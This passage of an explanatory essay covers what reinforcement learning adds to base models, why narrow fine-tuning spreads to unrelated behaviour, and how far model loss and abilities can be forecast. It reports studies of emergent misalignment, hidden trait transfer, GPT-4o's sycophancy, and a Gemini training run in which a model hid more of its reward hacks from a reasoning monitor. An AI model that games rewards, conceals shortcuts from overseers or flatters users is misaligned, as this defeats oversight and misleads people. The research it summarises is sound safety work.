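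One objection is that a model can guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for such answers even when the reasoning is bad. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, reinforcement learning improved scores at every *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. It is also nearly impossible to pass a full set of programming tests by luck, and the curves crossed on those tests too. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on some maths tests, but it can't explain the whole result.

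### Longer training and harder tasks

Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning does more than raise the odds of answers the base model could already produce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also stopped being able to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@256 can therefore stay the same even when the model has learned to solve new problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training can widen it. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models made little progress on program-writing tasks for a long time and then improved abruptly.

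Cai and colleagues helped models solve problems they had never solved before. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond their limit, then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the worked solutions came from a teacher model, so the result agrees with what Yue and colleagues said about distillation.

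The most informative experiments control what the model knows beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 72345 becomes 02345. The test problems chained two to four operations and used both kinds. Some models also saw examples of chains before reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

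| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 chains | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| The same, plus 300 chains | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Knowing both operations perfectly was not enough. But once the model sometimes completed a chain, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so it could solve many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

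Another small model, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to break the rule. After learning the operations separately, it failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt score to 47.6%. Qu then found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. Those few lucky successes were enough to start the learning, even though the 9,600 failed test attempts gave no sign that the model could learn the task.

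This may help explain a disagreement in the literature. An earlier experiment found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can't do this from scratch. It extended the skill to problems with up to five parts when the model was given examples of two-part problems, but achieved nothing without them.

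The training can also teach a model something when the model is already able to write a solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with longer versions, from the training data, and the model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could write formulas of that form, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. It mostly lacked the ability to tell when to use them.

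In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) could observe such changes move by move because their models played chess. They pretrained models with up to a billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. A move below 5% isn't necessarily very rare, since one with a probability of 4% has a 93% chance of turning up at least once in 64 attempts.

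In tasks with many steps, improving a model's odds on each step can amount to adding an ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and for practical purposes the model can't do the task. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. That training would have to use shorter or easier tasks, because the base model would almost never get a reward on the full one.

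Results for agents, which use tools over many steps, are consistent with this. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. The researchers attribute this to reweighting, in which training favoured strategies the base model already had, particularly ways of using retrieved information that more often led to a right answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve those tasks, since in some of Yue and colleagues' tests the base model overtook the trained one only after a hundred or more.

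Yue and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right about many of the training runs they studied, but it doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. They applied it only to current methods, and suggested that longer training and interaction over many turns might overcome the limit. Reinforcement learning still depends heavily on what the base model can do. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), it helped most when pretraining had included some hard problems but not many. The model had less left to gain if it had already seen plenty of them, and would have little to build on if it had seen none.

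### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning can add abilities, its effect should depend partly on how much of it developers do. There is little public information about how much the largest commercial models receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pretraining highly compute-intensive and post-training only moderately so. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, the last three training stages took about 16% of the cluster time, far more than their share of the tokens.

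Shen and colleagues estimated what share of computing should go to reinforcement learning in their chess models. The best share grew with the total computing budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. The estimate comes from chess alone, so the trend and the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots.

### Proofs that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.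 On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters a week earlier still expected a proof in about 2035. The forecasters all knew that language models learn by predicting text and then go through further training, but they didn't expect a proof so soon.

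The proof of the Riemann hypothesis rules out a crude version of the view that a language model is an estimate of human text, in which the model can only produce what people tend to write. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so no corpus contained a proof.

Shanahan's version, in which later training only skews the estimate, is harder to refute because a transformer gives every possible text some probability, so no output could contradict it. For the same reason, the view is of very little use for predicting outputs.

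It also describes the model alone, but Claude had help from Lean and Alpöge in producing the proof. If each line had a 99.99% chance of being valid when first written, the chance of writing 17 million valid lines in a row would be about one in 10⁷³⁸. With Lean, a model can find and replace bad steps, so the finished text can be far less probable than anything the model would write in one pass. Alpöge also steered the early work towards a combination of ideas that looked promising, before Claude moved ahead of him.

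For these reasons, we can't tell from the proof which training stage was responsible. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is an obvious candidate, because a program can check a proof in Lean and reward a correct one. But pretraining may have contributed more than it seems. The pretraining loss doesn't limit a model to human ability. The training text includes proofs that took their authors years to find, and predicting the next line of such a proof can take more skill than its author had.

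A pass@k test could in principle separate the contributions of the stages, but researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, computing budget and human guidance, and repeat the whole project many times. A single success by the finished system doesn't establish its success rate or show how the model would have performed before reinforcement learning.

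## Why can narrow training change unrelated behaviour?

A small amount of further training can bring out an ability that a pretrained model already has, as well as behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and in conversations unrelated to programming, the models began to express a wish to harm people.

### Insecure code

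Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a coding task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

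Two control conditions help to narrow down the cause:

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary help with code | Flawed code, with no warning | About 20% |
| Secure code | Ordinary help with code | Sound code | Almost none |
| Educational | Flawed code for a class on security | The same flawed code | Almost none |

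*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But the secure-code training was just as narrow and did no such damage, so any erosion must depend on the content of the data. The educational condition is more informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code under the same loss function, and only the user's request was different.

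Later experiments produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Even training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it. How often the effect appears varies a lot. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Olmo model on bad medical advice, and only 4.5% of its answers were both coherent and misaligned.

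### A trait hidden in numbers

Fine-tuning can pass on a trait even when the data never mention it, whereas a reader can see that something is wrong with the insecure code. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The trait generally failed to pass when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

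A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *a*. The teacher and student each start with both weights at 0. Raising the teacher's *a* to 1 changes its number answer to 1. The student then learns to answer 1 as well. Both weights contribute equally to the answer, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for owls, although it trained only on number answers. A student that starts with *a* = −1 and *b* = 2 already answers 1, so training on the same data leaves its weights unchanged.

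Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. If the teacher's weights have moved only slightly from the shared starting point, one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any inputs, can't make the student worse at whatever the teacher had learned. The proof doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, which changed the teacher's behaviour with a prompt and left its weights the same.

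It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that students pick up the trait only sometimes, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Cloud's team found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results. If the experiments are right, however, someone could understand the training data perfectly and still not foresee its effect on a particular model.

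### A flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that had the unwanted side effect of making the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

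The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data were. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives the frank reply 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. Two changes each add approval to the total reward with a weight of 0.3. With either change alone, the frank reply scores higher, 1.06 to 0.87. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.14 to 1.12, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

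Someone who knew about the new reward could have guessed the direction of the change, since people often like to be agreed with. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of their tests before release measured it. The automated tests had good results, and so did a trial with a small group of users, but the trial was a weak check because it measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

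Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a more systematic way to find out what a reward favours. A language model compares replies from successive versions of a model in training and proposes, in plain words, objectives that the reward may be encouraging. A small weighted set of these objectives accounted for more than 90% of the behaviour of several reward models. In one safety case study, the method found an unintended objective, a greater willingness to discuss illegal acts. So a complicated reward may have a short description, but this method finds it only after training.

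### A penalty on the wrong text

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report showing that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

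If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the model made about 46 silent hacks at the end of the run for every 11 at the start. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. This was a small training run, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

The reward explains the direction of the change well. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, but only the second option keeps the reward that the shortcut earns. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same problem in March 2025 and warned developers about it. But a forecaster would have needed to know what the penalty actually applied to. Someone who knew only what Google intended would have expected the model to take fewer shortcuts.

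### Choosing a character

Nothing in the insecure-code training rewarded hostility, so such an incentive does not explain the results. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the model has changed its estimate of which character it is playing. The pretraining corpus contains the words of a vast number of real and fictional people, and predicting those words requires some model of how each person would behave. Post-training then picks out one character, "the Assistant", and refines it.

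On this view, every training example is evidence about the Assistant. People who slip security holes into a stranger's code are more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user has asked for insecure code, writing it only shows that the Assistant follows instructions. By Bayes' rule,

P(character | request, reply) ∝ P(character | request) × P(reply | request, character)

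This is the same kind of mixture that pretraining produces, and here the circumstance missing from the text is the speaker's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of an honest Assistant, and that a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to plant a security hole. Three examples of insecure code make the odds even, and three more make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of the malicious Assistant. In the educational condition, both characters would supply the code the user wants, so the odds don't change.

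Taken literally, this calculation implies that the Assistant is almost certainly malicious after 6,000 examples. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered the eight questions harmlessly about four-fifths of the time. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, and the examples also fit other characters, such as someone who writes careless code but is otherwise decent.

The theory does make sense of some other odd results. A model trained to use archaic bird names also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although no training example had shown it doing so.

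There is supporting evidence inside the networks too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to show its opposite. They average the network's internal numbers in each case and subtract:

persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

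Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of this vector to the model's internal numbers while it writes, or weaken it by subtracting a multiple. They can also monitor a model by measuring how far its internal numbers lie in the vector's direction.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the internal feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment. In pretraining text, that feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The harmful answers therefore seem to reuse something the model learned by predicting text, before anyone fine-tuned it on bad examples.

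### Why the broad change may be easier

The persona selection model doesn't fully explain why training produces a malicious character when a narrower change would fit the data equally well. A model could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay as it was. If all the training examples are medical, the training loss is the same whether the model gives harmful advice only about medicine or about everything.

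In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made a model broadly misaligned. To confine the misalignment to medical advice, they had to add a KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust to disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

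One way to understand this is that the narrow model needs both a tendency to give harmful advice and a test for whether the question is medical, while the broad model needs only the tendency. This is a kind of simplicity bias, but what counts as simple depends on what the network learned in pretraining. A behaviour that would require changing millions of weights in an untrained network may require only a small change in a trained one. Turner and colleagues had previously induced broad misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which changes a layer's output along one direction.

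The two explanations are quite compatible. Pretraining makes the malicious character available to the model, and fine-tuning shifts the model towards it because that takes less change than learning an exception.

Harmful datasets do not all seem to cause misalignment through the same internal mechanism, however. In the Olmo models that Li and colleagues studied, the internal directions associated with misalignment after medical and after financial training were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). The medical and insecure-code directions scored −0.04. When the researchers removed the medical model's own direction, its misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the insecure-code direction from the same model, its misaligned answers rose to 15.3%.

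### What anyone predicted beforehand

The idea that language models simulate characters goes back to at least 2022, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. But Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and experts surveyed before publication failed to predict it. The idea deserves less credit for fitting this result because people who already knew the idea didn't expect the result.

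It has been more useful since then because it suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, as in the educational condition. The resulting models behave well in standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that certain contexts can still trigger the full range of harmful behaviour. The same was true when developers mixed in harmless data or followed the bad training with good examples. The researchers warn that the triggers are hard to list in advance.

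Persona vectors can help predict how training will change a model's character. Before training, Chen and colleagues measured how far the replies in a training set lay along a vector, and used this to flag data likely to cause a shift. The comparison of broad and narrow solutions is harder to use for prediction, because Soligo and colleagues had to train both kinds of model to find out which solution was easier.

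Li and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning. They took 822 chatbot prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal numbers for each prompt lay from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful training.

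This is a good result, but it is limited as a forecast. The researchers reported the correlation for the best network layer, which they could identify only after seeing the results, although many other layers also worked. They also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces noise. The distance can help predict where a change will appear, but not whether it will be harmful. Training examples with secure and insecure code can contain very similar requests, so the distances would be about the same for both, but only the insecure code causes the problem.

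The forecast also failed for small changes of wording. When the team added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question typically spanned 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Distance hardly predicted these differences. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it can be fitted only after training the model and seeing how it behaves.

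Li and colleagues also think their results count against the idea of an evil persona. They compared three ways of making a model malicious: training it on insecure code, telling it to be evil, and showing it eight evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness for each.

| Model | Insecure-code training | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
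| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

A model playing a villain throughout should be harmful wherever it has the chance, however far the question is from the training data. Models prompted to be evil mostly show no consistent effect of that distance, but fine-tuned models do. Olmo is an exception, because instructing it to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

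A stronger objection comes from their experiments with format, in which they rewrote bad advice as computer code that returned the same advice. On average, the code versions cut the rate of misalignment by about half. The advice, and so presumably the character of whoever gives it, was the same in both formats. The implied character and the resemblance between a new prompt and the training data probably both matter, but nobody has a formula that combines them.

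### When developers want a change to spread

A few thousand bad examples can spoil a model's general behaviour, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that good examples can, in some cases, improve it just as widely. In experiments with older Claude models, the Anthropic researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing the choice oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

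Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. At least in these experiments, learning the reasons for good conduct seems to have affected behaviour more widely than practising it.

Jack Lindsey, one of the proponents of the persona selection model, gave a less encouraging assessment in a 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that one obvious method generalised badly, so his assessment doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests that their successes are not yet typical.

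The persona selection model can explain why the effects of bad examples might spread more easily than those of good ones. If a model already plays a decent assistant, another decent reply is likely, so training on it provides little new evidence about which character to play. A planted security hole is much less likely from a decent assistant, so it shifts the odds between characters much further. This account is plausible, but it is easy to construct after seeing both results, and it doesn't predict which good examples will work.

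Asking what sort of character would give the training replies may still be a useful short rule for predicting how a model will behave. It explains the insecure-code experiment better than the loss function does, because the loss function was the same in the educational condition, where the harm did not appear. The rule is short because it relies on everything the model has learned about people, and on the forecaster's own knowledge of them. It may become less reliable if longer and more intensive post-training makes assistants less like any character from the pretraining text, a possibility Anthropic raises. Companies increased the scale of post-training substantially during 2025.

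## Which parts of a model's behaviour can be predicted?

A forecaster can work out the likely direction of a change in behaviour by asking what sort of character would write the training replies, but this method gives no numbers. Developers can forecast a model's average loss much more precisely, and can do so before they train the model.

### The loss of a model nobody has trained

The team behind Chinchilla worked out how to do this by training more than 400 smaller models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the results with one formula:

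L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, so it estimates the entropy of the source. The second and third terms are the extra losses from limited network size and limited text, respectively. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the number of weights therefore removes about 21% of the second term, and doubling the text removes about 18% of the third.

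DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights. The formula implied that the same computing budget would give a better result if the team spent it on a smaller network and much more text:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

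The team then trained Chinchilla, which has more than four times as many weights as any model used in the fit. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and did better on most other tests.

OpenAI extrapolated further for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing.

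The definition of cross-entropy doesn't imply a power law or give the exponents, so developers have to measure them, and small errors in the fit grow as it is extrapolated further. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and got E = 1.82 and different values for the other constants. Their fit predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, quite close to the original fit's 1.94. For a model with 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much text, their fit predicts 1.85, compared with 1.75 from the original.

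### The break in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for the models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the methods used to build AI systems mostly harness the intelligence produced by the "much simpler and less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a very large corpus. He proposes that companies use the loss as a shared measure of progress and set common limits on it.

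The figures are log-perplexities, or cross-entropy losses in nats, measured on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The loss is an average over tokens, so small differences add up over a long text. Lowering it from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical thousand-token stretch of code e¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁶⁵) times as probable.

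In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

Hoffmann's formula suggests that progress from scaling will slow. Multiplying both Chinchilla's weights and its training text by ten, which takes a hundred times as much computing, lowers the predicted loss by 0.12. Doing the same again lowers it by only 0.06.

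The break doesn't refute the formula, though, because the formula relates loss to model size and the amount of training text, while OpenAI plotted loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would like to see loss plotted against training computation. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

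The constants also apply to only one training recipe, and developers keep changing their recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The formula has no term for either improvement. The runs were tiny by commercial standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the factors may differ for large models.

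In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an undramatic explanation for the break. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with spare computing power ready to use. This fits the timing. gw treats this explanation as the default unless another explains the break better, but does not claim to know it is right.

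Some of the break may come from the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is a small sample. OpenAI also changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which altered what counts as one token. The blog's author doubts that these problems explain the break.

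A developer can therefore forecast its next model's loss well if it keeps the same training recipe and knows how large the training run will be. An outsider forecasting the loss two years from now also has to predict what the developer's researchers will discover.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Once a training run has started, the beginning of its curve gives further evidence about the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real runs and had forecasters predict the rest of each curve from its first 20%, the run's settings, a description and parts of its code. The forecasters included 11 language models and several statistical methods.

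The researchers scored each forecast by its skill, which is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. A skill of 0.66 means the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

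Loss curves are so smooth that a method given no information about the experiment predicts them almost as well as the best language model does. Reward curves are noisy, and information about what the training is meant to do helps in predicting them. About a third of the best language model's advantage on reward curves came from reading the experiment's description and code.

The researchers also trained models with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves did not show its effect. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read a description of the change and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right only 46% of the time.

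No method could reliably identify the runs that would eventually fail. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied the forecasts to AI agents doing research. Given all the runs on a task together, the forecaster could rank tasks fairly well by how much scores would still improve (rank correlation 0.72). For a single agent's run, it did no better than assuming the score would not change.

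### Why a smooth improvement can look like a jump

We can't tell from a forecast of the loss what the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models.

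Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how the tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

Suppose a test gives a point only if all ten tokens of an answer are correct. Suppose also that every token is equally hard and that each tenfold increase in computing halves the model's loss on each correct token.

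| Computing | Surprise per token (nats) | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, and the third would get about two right. It would be hard to predict the last two rows from those scores alone, but someone who measured the surprise could see it halving each time and predict the 37%.

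The jump still matters to anyone who needs a completely correct answer, since a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument shows that such a jump may be predictable from a finer measurement, but not that the finer measurement always improves smoothly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

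### Forecasting test scores

OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results using a finer measurement, the average logarithm of the pass rate on sets of programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing. The forecasts were good for most difficulty levels, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues predicted a model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then converted that loss into a score. Using small models that took about 1% of the computing used to train two larger models, they predicted the larger models' scores to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

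Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30% will still choose wrongly if another option has risen to 35%. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

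These methods all work best on a model that has just finished pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength at that point but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

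Trends in the scores themselves can also break. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so extending the old trend would have predicted only about half of the later growth. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The exception was a test that gives a model no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

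Forecasting which new abilities will appear is harder still. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but a loss value doesn't indicate what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This seems fair, since the forecasts that have worked were for existing tests that smaller models could already partly do.

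### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

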